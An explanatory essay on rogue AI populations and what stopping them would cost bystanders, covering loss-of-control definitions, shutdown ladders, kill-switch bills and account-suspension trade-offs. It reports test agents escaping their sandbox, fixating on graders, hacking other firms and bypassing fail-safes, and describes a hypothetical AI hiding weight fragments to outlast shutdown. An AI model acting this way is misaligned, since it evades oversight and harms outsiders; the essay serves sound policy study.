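# Collateral costs and public tolerance of drastic measures against rogue AI

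## What a rogue AI population is and what stopping one could cost bystanders

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of any person or organisation. Most of the concern is about agents, which are programs built on a language model that can browse the web, write and run code, and work through long tasks with little supervision. A rogue population would be many copies of such a system that keep themselves running by obtaining money and computing power. Nobody has found one. If one appeared, its copies would use rented servers, household devices and payment networks that millions of other people depend on, and the most forceful ways of stopping it would harm those people too. People and firms harmed in this way are bystanders, and the harm is a collateral cost.

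### What would make a population hard to stop

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, defined a system capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" as one that can, with no human help, make money (METR's examples are freelance work and cybercrime), turn the money into more computing power, and install and improve itself on new machines. Installing itself means copying its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, along with the software around them. METR deliberately left escape from the developer out of the definition. A population could also start from weights that someone stole or leaked. In its 2024 threat model, METR added the ability to avoid shutdown, arguing that copies hidden in many separate clusters of machines would be impractical to shut down.

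*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a further stage, in which copies that hide better or earn more would outlast the rest and multiply. If so, a partly successful clean-up would leave behind the copies that are hardest to find, and the next attempt would have to be harsher.

Policymakers mostly discuss rogue AI populations under the heading of "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves the term for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". By this definition, if a government could remove a rogue population only by switching off most of the country's data centres, that would count as a loss of control largely because of the harm the switch-off would do to everyone else.

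Other definitions set a lower bar. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), developers have lost control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sets the bar lower still. It includes any AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which would cover much ordinary chatbot misbehaviour. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the competing definitions for the safety organisation Apollo Research in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*. They warned that without a workable definition officials could both raise false alarms and miss early warning signs. They propose a scale based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" covers harm that is fairly easy to contain, "bounded"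 loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost, and "strict" loss of control is permanent, as with human extinction. Arguments about collateral costs belong almost entirely to the bounded case, because no measure works against strict loss of control, and deviation doesn't call for a drastic measure, meaning one that hits many people or machines not individually suspected or that is hard to reverse.

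Stopping a rogue AI can mean containment, which keeps it from spreading or acting but may leave copies in existence, or eradication, which removes every copy. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, treats the two as consecutive stages, because a government that relaxes containment before it has dealt with the copies has to start over, and a hostile system might have left dormant clones on scattered devices. For bystanders, the difference is mostly in how long the disruption lasts. A network shutdown that lasts an afternoon is a nuisance, but one that has to last until somebody has checked every device is much more serious.

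### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

The nearest thing to a real case happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, which measures hacking ability by having an agent break a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on their tasks found a way online, left messages for one another on an internal server, and searched other companies' systems for answers. From July 10 they used login credentials exposed on the internet and previously unknown security flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data. Roughly 700 agents took part, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion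 on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, staff began stopping the test runs, and on July 21 the company announced that its models were responsible.

This was a test that escaped containment, and it lacked nearly everything in METR's definition. The agents ran on computing power that OpenAI supplied and paid for, so they didn't need to earn money to keep running. OpenAI's account describes no copy of the model setting up on machines of its own, and the company was later able to quarantine the weights of the model mainly responsible. The agents were also focused on the exam. Many already had the right answer but carried on because their reasoning had fixed on what the grading software might check. They could not keep going once OpenAI ended the runs.

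Some of this is based only on OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published an analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. That period excludes the agents' later push into OpenAI's own research cluster, from July 13 to 19.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem*, a technology-law scholar objects to the word "rogue", arguing that only humans go rogue and that the headlines make the companies look like helpless onlookers when they had failed to specify what their software was allowed to do. That seems right for July, when there was an operator with a stop button. The objection is weaker for a population that has no operator. As used here, "rogue" does not imply malice or motive.

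The response also did little harm to outsiders. OpenAI stopped its own tests, delayed training runs and reported no effect on customer data or the availability of its products. The harm to outsiders came from the breach itself. Tom's Guide reported that OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations that its models may have bypassed their security or otherwise affected their sites.

### Has a self-sustaining population appeared since?

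No rogue AI population has been publicly documented. In October, Sourbut (2026) sorted the year's incidents in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* and found that AI systems had already broken out of test environments and into other people's systems, but that full escape was still hypothetical. The other incidents that companies disclosed in the summer fit this description. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet during tests and entered the systems of three organisations. Google and Meta reported similar accidents, which they traced to misconfigured test environments.

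The closest candidate is a criminal tool that researchers at the security firm Symantec named Skynet, an agent that attacked a decoy AI server they set up over the summer. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that the agent searches for exposed AI systems, takes them over, installs software that mines cryptocurrency and uses the victims' computing power to find more victims. Its instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Symantec read the design as one "meant to sustain itself, with each compromise capable of funding the next". This is METR's loop of income and computing power, with the large difference that people wrote the instructions, launched the agent and presumably collect the proceeds. The agent also seems to rely on models that it finds already running, and Symantec's report gives no figure for how many systems it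 captured.

In February, the International AI Safety Report judged that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing identity checks to rent cloud computers. But its chart of replication tasks scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both long superseded. By October, Anthropic was describing "signs of life for AI worms", according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*. Anthropic's researchers had tested 15 cheap Android TV boxes and concluded that small models might be months away from copying themselves across such devices, with the number of copies doubling every few days. This evidence came from tests, and the researchers had not observed such copying in the wild. A population on TV boxes could not be stopped by switching off a data centre, which matters for the choice of response.

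### Six steps from monitoring to the power grid

The most explicit list of ways to stop a rogue AI population is in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, October 2026), a Brown University paper on whether US authorities could cut a rogue system's electricity. It orders the options in steps, with grid disconnection last because it is the least precise and the costliest. For each step, the paper lists who would act and why the step might fail. The last column below is an inference from what each step switches off.

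| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer or deployer | The system conceals its activity, or nobody watches closely | Ordinary users, whose activity the monitors also read |
| 2. Voluntary disconnection from the network, withdrawal of logins | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds accounts nobody knows about | Customers and staff who rely on the same logins or connection |
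| 3. Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run elsewhere | Everyone who uses that model |
| 4. Shutdown of the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Other tenants of the building, and their customers |
| 5. Compelled disconnection from the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, data-centre operators | One missed connection is enough | Firms and households whose traffic takes the same routes |
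| 6. Disconnection from the power grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power, or machines abroad | Everyone in the facility, and neighbours on the same supply if the cut is wide |

In the first three steps, the costs fall mainly on the company that built or deployed the system and on its customers, who at least chose to deal with it. OpenAI's response in July stayed within these steps. From step 4 onwards, the costs fall on strangers. In an illustrative scenario from Colgan and colleagues, a mid-sized firm runs a hacking agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, where many companies keep their machines. Within weeks the agent has unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. Closing the building would stop the agent, but it would also cut off every other tenant. If a hospital kept its records there, the closure would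 add to the harm the agent had already done to it.

Gruetzemacher's scale goes further than the ladder. Its top class includes shutting down power and industrial production entirely, with "catastrophic collateral damage accepted" to prevent an existential outcome. Such a shutdown would harm bystanders because an advanced system depends on data centres, networks, power, factories and robots, and all of these except perhaps robots already serve nearly everyone.

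Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that their ladder suits a moderately dangerous system on hardware that somebody can locate, and is unlikely to work against an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can find it. A rogue population is by definition spread out, so measures against it have to target the income, rented computers and connections its copies share. The ladder leaves out three such measures.

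In a mass account suspension, banks, cloud companies and online platforms would freeze every account that resembles a rogue agent's. Companies already suspend accounts for abuse, but these are targeted measures, each aimed at one identified account, machine or operator. For example, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of its bans chosen because investigators had enough detail on what each account had done. A mass suspension would skip the individual investigation and freeze the accounts of freelancers, small traders and anyone else whose activity looks automated.

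Under address blocking, internet providers would refuse traffic to or from the numerical addresses that rogue copies use. Many websites can share one address, so blocking it could also cut off the owners and visitors of unrelated sites. Symantec's decoy server received over 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of distinct addresses, which gives some indication of the possible scale. Some of those addresses probably belonged to people whose machines attackers had captured.

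Cryptocurrency restrictions would close off a way to pay without a bank checking the customer's identity. They range from rules for exchanges to bans on whole networks, and they burden holders and businesses that use the same networks lawfully.

### Two ways to be wrong

Each of these measures depends on a judgement about who or what is rogue. That judgement can be a false positive, which treats a legitimate user, site or machine as rogue, or a miss, which leaves a rogue one running.

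In 2026 there was one missed warning and something close to a false alarm. An OpenAI team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not grasp what that meant, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such signs. In November, after disruptions at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, US Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin relayed an unnamed contact's belief that superintelligence might be behind them, though he also said he was 98 per cent certain that they were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* lists the causes that investigators and companies found, including a router installation, a software bug and a network-capacity problem.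 Responding to the rumour with step 5 or 6 would have added a second outage to the first.

Catching more rogue accounts usually means suspending more innocent ones, because the two can look alike. A rogue agent's account and a busy freelancer's account can both send thousands of messages at night and move money quickly. A detection system scores each account, and someone has to choose the score that triggers suspension. In an invented example, 1,000 of ten million accounts are rogue. A loose cut-off that catches 90 per cent of the rogue accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others suspends 900 rogue accounts and about 100,000 innocent ones. A strict cut-off that catches half and wrongly flags 0.05 per cent suspends 500 rogue accounts and about 5,000 innocent ones. The strict cut-off suspends about 95,000 fewer innocent accounts but leaves 500 rogue accounts open instead of 100.

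That might be an easy choice with ordinary fraud, but rogue copies multiply. If each open account supports one copy and the copies double every three days, the 500 would be back to 1,000 in three days and the 100 in about ten. Whether the extra week is worth 95,000 wrongful suspensions depends on what the authorities can do with it. Better evidence could reduce both kinds of error, but the copies keep doubling while investigators collect it.

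People who have thought about this choice favor three approaches. Some would act early and broadly, accepting heavy harm to bystanders at the start because every surviving copy can multiply. Others would act only against identified accounts, machines and operators, because the harm to bystanders is certain and the benefit of broader measures is speculative. A third group would work on making shutdowns less harmful before anyone needs one, so that whoever has to order one has less reason to fear the consequences.

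## The case for acting early and broadly

The case for accepting heavy disruption early starts from the expectation that rogue copies would multiply during any delay. It has four premises:

1. The population keeps growing while the authorities deliberate.
2. Removing it costs more, and hurts more bystanders, the larger it gets.
3. Failing to remove it would be far worse than the disruption.
4. The measures work well enough to be worth their price.

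Nobody seems to have published the argument in exactly this form, but much of it is in Gruetzemacher's framework for managing incidents. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists what an emergency shutdown would need. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a way to cut the world's computing power for a year or two. All of these writers attach conditions that a blunter advocate of early action would drop.

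How fast a rogue AI population grows, what removal costs, how well it works and how much it harms bystanders are factual questions. Later sections review past shutdowns, account suspensions and eradication campaigns for evidence on these questions. The harm the population would do if nobody removed it is a forecast that past cases cannot settle. How much certain harm to accept to avoid an uncertain one is a judgement.

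### The window for cheap action

Gruetzemacher classifies hostile AI systems by how capable they are and how deeply they have embedded themselves in infrastructure. A capable system that has only just escaped control still depends on computers that somebody could identify. He calls this short phase the "self-exfiltration window". Once the system has spread and built spare infrastructure, it may hold money or physical assets and have prepared for countermeasures. His framework also includes a "swarm" of modestly capable agents on cloud servers and household devices, which is closer to a rogue population. The swarm is hard to eradicate because its agents are widespread, copy themselves and adapt.

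Barnett and colleagues make a similar distinction. In their optimistic case, a rogue AI has reached only a few data centres, which authorities can find and switch off. In their pessimistic case, many copies run on personal computers or a network of hijacked machines, and finding them all could be "effectively impossible". If that is right, closing five data centres in the first week inconveniences their customers, but waiting may force a government to choose between leaving the copies running and disrupting almost everyone's devices.

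Some people in the industry think this choice could come soon. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a lasting network of hijacked machines (quoted in Hindustan Times, *What exactly are the AI chiefs suddenly so worried about?*). Amodei was arguing for slower AI development, not emergency shutdowns, but on his timetable governments would have little time to learn by trial and error. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports that President Trump called such warnings "a hoax" and that *National Review* distrusted executives who might profit from regulation. It is fair to question the executives' motives, but doing so doesn't settle how fast a swarm could spread.

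A better objection to the growth premise is that a population of AI copies needs machines and income, and both are limited. Copies would compete for the same poorly secured devices and the same freelance work, and growth would slow once the easiest targets and jobs were taken. If the population levelled off at a size that ordinary policing could manage, a few weeks of deliberation would do little harm. Nobody knows where it would level off, because no such population has existed. The section on entrenchment calculates the effects of delay at different growth rates.

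Officials may not notice when growth begins, even if it is fast. IST's *Q&A* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's interview with its own researchers, describes loss of control as arriving "Gradually, and then suddenly", with no clear signal at the start. The warning that OpenAI missed in late May fits this description. So even if acting early does less collateral damage, it would often mean acting on ambiguous evidence.

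The premise that removal costs rise with size is also open to question, because a larger population leaves more traces. Copies of one model probably share software, habits and payment routes, so investigators who have captured a thousand can build a more accurate detector than those who have captured three. A few weeks' delay might then let the authorities replace a broad measure with a narrow one. Defenders of early action can answer that the copies a detector misses are the ones that multiply. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger would depend on how much the copies change between captures.

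### Weighing the harm against the disruption

The argument doesn't require anyone to be sure that the threat is real. Let C be the cost of a drastic measure to everyone it hits, and H the harm from a population that nobody can remove. Let p be the probability that the warning is real and that the population would become impossible to remove if left alone. Let e be the extra chance of removal that the drastic measure gives over the best targeted one. The measure is worth taking when

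p × e × H > C.

If H is a thousand times C, p is 1 per cent and e is 20 per cent, the expected benefit is twice the cost. An official who followed this reasoning would order the shutdown knowing that 99 times out of 100 there would be no such threat.

The case for a drastic measure depends almost entirely on how much harm the rogue AI would do. Amodei estimated that the botnet he described could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The world economy produces roughly $300 billion of goods and services a day, so a shutdown that halted a tenth of it for a month would cost about $900 billion. By these estimates, the shutdown would do at least as much damage as the botnet, even without accounting for the chance that the warning was false or that the measure would fail. A botnet of that kind could justify closing some data centres but not disrupting whole economies.

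The case for the harshest measures therefore depends on a much worse outcome, in which people permanently lose control of their own affairs. Defenders can rightly point out that an economy can recover from a month offline, while people could not recover from this loss of control. But Gruetzemacher expects a widespread loss of power to disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, and some of them would die.

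Letting H grow without limit also creates a problem. If the harm is large enough, the inequality holds for almost any p, including the probability that a superintelligence caused November's airline and bank outages. Officials following this rule would act on every rumour, so it wouldn't help them choose between warnings. They need a minimum level of evidence, but waiting for any minimum loses part of the advantage of acting early.

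### Gruetzemacher's three classes

Gruetzemacher recommends matching the severity of the measures to the severity of the incident. He also distinguishes hostile systems, which work against the response, from accidental losses of control, such as many automated systems reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene. Against a hostile system he recommends escalating measures, each requiring authorisation from a higher level than the last. For accidents he recommends circuit breakers, which are stops prepared in advance that trigger automatically and are easy to reset.

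| Class | Against a hostile system | For an accidental loss of control | Likely harm to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI deployed as a countermeasure | Automatic kill switches, closed test environments, human checkpoints | At most, the customers of one data centre |
| 1 | Splitting or cutting networks, closing computing clusters or cloud regions, disabling robots | Emergency shutdown orders, national network separation, limits on computing power | Severe economic damage, with possible collapse of supply chains |
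| 2 | Shutting down power and industrial production | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries, cutting links across borders | Catastrophic, through medical, food and water supplies |

Closing an entire data centre still counts as Class 0, the mildest category, even if a hospital loses its records as a result, as in Colgan and colleagues' scenario. Gruetzemacher doubts that many incidents would call for closing just two or three data centres, because a system that has spread beyond one building has probably spread widely. A government facing a rogue population might therefore have to go from isolating single machines to disrupting networks, with little in between.

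His test for moving up a class requires the damage from the incident to be about as large as the damage the measures would cause. This guards sensibly against overreaction but makes it hard to act early. If officials count only the damage already done, a growing population will have left the self-exfiltration window long before its damage meets the test. To act sooner, they would have to count the damage they expect, which again requires guessing p and H.

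Gruetzemacher accepts catastrophic damage only in Class 2, which he reserves for the imminent disempowerment of humanity. Because a false alarm would be so destructive, he thinks automatic triggers are generally a bad idea for Class 2, and he asks for extremely confident verification and approval from the highest political authority. He concedes that officials probably could not get that confidence quickly, so Class 2 makes more sense as a last resort than as an early measure. He allows that an automatic trigger with an extreme threshold might be useful if the loss of control has already damaged people's ability to respond. Apart from that exception, his framework supports early and broad action only up to Class 1.

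### Holding measures until the threat is gone

Gruetzemacher wants governments to keep measures against a hostile system in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He says lifting them while copies survive "essentially resets the clock", and the system might have learned from its first failure.

In his example of how this could happen, a hostile AI splits its weights into pieces before the shutdown and hides them across many household devices. It leaves behind a small program that can reach those devices and read the news. When the program finds signs that governments are relaxing their measures, it reassembles the model and starts it with a prompt written in advance. He admits that a model running this way would need an excessive amount of computation and would be very slow, but even a slow copy could look for better machines.

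Advocates of early action have a good reason to adopt this rule, because if a broad measure is lifted too soon, bystanders will have suffered for no lasting benefit. But the rule has no clear end point. To verify that nothing remains, officials would have to show that no device anywhere holds a dormant copy, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework. The surest method he identifies is to leave some measures in place indefinitely or to replace the networks and computers altogether, which he thinks governments are unlikely to do short of a near-existential disaster. Meanwhile the damage from the measures mounts. As a partial answer, he says recovery can begin while a contained system survives, though it would be harder and more painful.

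A case for early action that counts only the first week of disruption understates C. If verification takes six months, the case should count six months of disruption, unless officials can replace the broad measure with a narrower one as they learn where the copies are.

### Whether the measures would work

The premise about effectiveness is probably the weakest of the four. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three conditions for an off switch to work: people must identify the danger in time, the danger must be confined to components they can reach, and stopping it must not create a greater hazard. All three could fail with a rogue population. The switch would also do nothing about consequences already under way, such as a payment that has cleared or a program that other people have installed. The Week also reports on Senator John Kennedy's bill to require a kill switch in AI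 models, which would presumably help most while the developer still controls every copy.

Barnett and colleagues are frank about this difficulty. They list four capabilities that authorities would want in an emergency:

- Finding the hardware that a rogue AI runs on, for example through its internet address, or with tools that recognise text written by an AI.
- Slowing its spread, through strict identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and freelance websites, repairs to security flaws before the AI can use them, and publicity urging people not to cooperate with it.
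- Shutting it down as a last resort. For copies on personal computers, they suggest research into cutting parts of the power grid, weapons that disable electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and cyber weapons.
- Circuit breakers on stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that a failure in one place doesn't cascade.

They do not claim that the last-resort measures would work, and say it is unclear whether shutting down a widely spread system is technically feasible. An electromagnetic pulse would also destroy the equipment of everyone in the area. Identity checks are much milder, but they would apply to everyone who rents a server or looks for work online.

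Several tools that would make a shutdown more precise did not exist when the MIRI paper appeared in July 2025. Barnett and colleagues judged that authorities could already track chip shipments and inspect data centres. They gave their lowest rating, for ideas with no working prototype, to chips that report their own location, chips that enforce limits on their use, and monitoring of consumer computers. They also warned that tracking AI hardware internationally would only get harder with delay. So preparation is urgent on their account, and governments that neglect it would have only the cruder measures when they needed to act early.

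Buterin proposes building, in advance, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that lets it run only if it receives three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would apply to every device at once, so no government could quietly exempt its army. If the bodies withheld them, all the equipped hardware would stop, while phones and laptops would keep working. Buterin says he would support this if liability rules proved too weak, and argues that having the ability to pause would harm developers little until someone used it.

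Buterin thinks cutting computing power by 90 to 99 per cent could decide whether a runaway superintelligence wins or loses a fast fight against the people trying to stop it, because the quality of AI depends heavily on computing power. That seems plausible for a system that needs large data centres, but less convincing for a population of AIs on cheap household devices, which the scheme leaves alone by design. The people fighting the AI would also lose computing power, including any AI tools they were using to find the copies. Hospitals and firms that had come to rely on AI services could lose them for up to two years.

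Buterin calls the scheme a temporary stopgap because he expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years. In December 2025 he still preferred it to a ban on new data centres, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*. By November 2026 he also favoured slowing the construction of data centres. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026) gives his reason, which is that better algorithms will let today's data centres do in four years or less what larger ones could do in two. Such progress would also limit what a pause could achieve against a rogue population. If researchers kept improving algorithms during the pause, models that fit on household devices would become more capable while the data centres stood idle.

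## The case for narrow measures only

The people who make this case mostly work on other problems. Some track government internet blackouts, some study emergency powers, and some doubt that AI needs exceptional rules at all. They argue that broad measures mainly harm people who have done nothing wrong, seldom remove their target, and give officials a power that they can later use for something else. They also argue that companies can end the incidents that are likely to occur by stopping particular agents, so the harm to bystanders would achieve little. Critics have an answer to each premise, and they object to the whole argument because nobody can act narrowly against an agent they have not found.

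### Who a broad measure hits

In the earlier invented example of ten million accounts, the loose cut-off suspended about 110 innocent people for every rogue account. Officials who disconnect a whole network don't try to separate innocent users from rogue accounts.

The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, opposes government-ordered internet shutdowns everywhere, partly because they can stop first responders and healthcare providers from coordinating in an emergency. Hanna Kreitem, who advises the society, calls them "never a proportionate measure" in *Governments, don’t shut down the internet*. The society's policy brief on shutdowns cites a 2011 report by Frank La Rue, then the UN's special rapporteur on free expression, for the view that cutting people off is disproportionate whatever the justification, and so violates the International Covenant on Civil and Political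 Rights. A rapporteur's opinion does not bind governments, and La Rue was concerned with states that restrict their citizens' speech.

The nearest AI example, from June 2026, did not involve a rogue agent. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a sudden withdrawal could immediately disrupt any work that depends on the model. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to be more exposed because they are more likely to rely on the same few models.

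Advocates of broad action can reply that the number of innocent people affected doesn't settle how badly each is hurt. A million people offline for an hour might lose less than a few hundred organisations with a hacking agent inside their systems. Advocates can also point to the June order, in which officials named a limited group but the company shut down service worldwide because it could not tell who belonged to that group. An order against rogue accounts would also become a general shutdown if nobody could tell which accounts were rogue.

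### Whether a broad measure reaches its target

The Internet Society sees "a lack of evidence" that shutdowns solve the problems governments cite to justify them. The digital-rights organisation Access Now reports in its summary *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* that the Russian government cut connections in virtually every region in 2025, hundreds or even thousands of times. The government mostly justified the cuts as protection against drones, but drones don't strictly need mobile internet, and many of the cuts came in places with no drone attacks. Access Now has catalogued 17 shutdowns inside Russia so far and is still verifying the total.

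An incomplete shutdown also tempts officials to widen it. The annual report *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) describes people turning to satellite internet when ground networks went down. Authorities then targeted satellite internet too, with 14 such shutdowns in seven countries in 2025, up from four in 2024. Officials trying to isolate a population of rogue AI agents would face the same temptation, because one missed connection is enough for an agent to stay online, as Colgan and colleagues point out.

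This evidence applies only partly to rogue AI. Many of these governments wanted to stop people from communicating, and a shutdown can do that fairly well. Rogue copies need the network to earn money and rent servers, so a shutdown would probably contain them while it lasted. But copies on captured machines could resume when the connection returned.

### What the words "kill switch" leave out

Several bills in the US Congress would require a "kill switch" for powerful AI systems. In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would activate it, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Proposals differ on who should decide. One bill would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*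 (2026), while Anthropic favours leaving the decision to a federal judge.

Other critics think the phrase "kill switch" is misleading. Wintermeier argues in *Why calling for a 'kill switch' is the wrong way to think* that the metaphor hides how AI models work and how they get out of control. In Hall's Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, contrasts AI with a factory, where one switch stops all the machines. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, calls the idea of a single switch "reductive" because so many technologies are interconnected. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers to speak of "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system.

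The term "kill switch" affects how people judge collateral harm because it suggests a single decision with a single set of consequences. To stop a rogue AI population spread over many operators, officials would have to give separate orders to cloud companies, internet providers and perhaps device makers in several countries, and each order would harm different bystanders. Someone who supported a "kill switch" in the abstract might reject many of those orders after seeing them listed.

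Supporters of the bills can accept most of this. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a duty to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut" systems down, which is a graded set of responses despite the title. The campaign group ControlAI, in *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, worries more about having nothing ready. A developer who noticed a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. That is a reason to prepare stops in advance, and it applies equally to narrow and broad ones.

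### Powers that outlast the emergency

Rosson and Anthonio counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the highest total since Access Now began tracking them in 2016. Armed conflict triggered 125 of them and protests triggered 64, and authorities also cut access around elections and exams. Seventy coincided with grave human rights abuses, and 75 continued into 2026. Schneier on Security's *How Governments Turn the Internet into a Weapon* (2025) covers shutdowns that autumn in Tanzania, Cameroon, Pakistan and Nigeria, and reports that authorities gave no official justification in all but one case. Access Now concludes that "not a single shutdown is acceptable".

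None of these governments was fighting a rogue AI, and a democracy with working courts might behave better. Still, the count shows that officials in dozens of countries have been willing to use the power.

The order against Anthropic is a milder example from a democracy. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the Commerce Department most likely relied on export-control rules, which it had used in AI mainly to restrict chip sales. Those rules let the department impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also reveal.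 Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible but wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. The critic in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* likewise objects most to the lack of any rules for switching a model off.

Outsiders might also seize the power to order shutdowns. An opinion piece in CyberScoop compares a mandatory shutdown mechanism with the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while keeping a way in for the government. A year later researchers found a flaw that let unauthorised people use the government's way in. The piece concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because a shutdown mechanism, unlike the Clipper Chip, does not endanger the secrecy of messages. But a criminal or a rogue agent that learned to trigger mandatory shutdowns could cause the disruption that officials were trying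 to limit.

The usual reply is that legal limits can restrain misuse. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes one design, in which an independent evaluator would report a grave risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to present its evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to halt the model's release. The risk would have to involve at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or injured. These limits would probably have stopped or at least delayed the June order, but they would also delay a justified one. If copies of a rogue AI doubled every three days, their number could double before the department received the report.

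### Stopping one agent at a time

Tools for narrow action already exist. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce-owned MuleSoft. An operator can use it to halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account in an emergency. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

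Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation who has studied more extreme options, told Hall that local action could be enough for the incidents seen so far. Where a company controls the servers, he said, "You literally unplug a cable." OpenAI's response in July supports his view, since the agents stopped when the company ended its test runs.

The record gives less reason to expect that anyone will shut a system down quickly. Tom's Hardware mentions an OpenAI agent that failed to respond to a kill switch and bypassed several fail-safes before someone stopped it by hand. Rep. Ted Lieu's office complains in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) that OpenAI's agents "roamed the internet unchecked for four days" in July. Vermeer himself doubts that companies have the incentive to use a switch, even where one would be trivial to build, because they lose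 money and competitive position when they shut a system down.

All these tools also work only if someone knows which agent to stop. In July, the agents ran on their operator's own computers, and the operator had logs. Copies on household devices, or on servers rented under false names, would have no such operator. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point, quoted by ITPro, says of AI spread across phones, laptops and data centres: "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." The identity checks that Barnett and colleagues propose might reveal more copies, but keeping the response narrow this way would burden every customer.

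This is the most serious objection to the narrow view, and defenders have two reasonable answers. An identity check burdens a bystander much less than losing an account or a connection. A broad measure also needs identification, because under Gruetzemacher's rule officials can lift it only once they have verified that the threat is gone. A broad measure would give officials time to search, but how much that time is worth is an open question.

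### Resilience as the alternative

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, advocate "resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks" in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Resilience is a system's ability to withstand harm, adapt and recover, and as a defence it doesn't depend on finding the agent. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society roughly as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that if so, drastic restrictions adopted for fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse.

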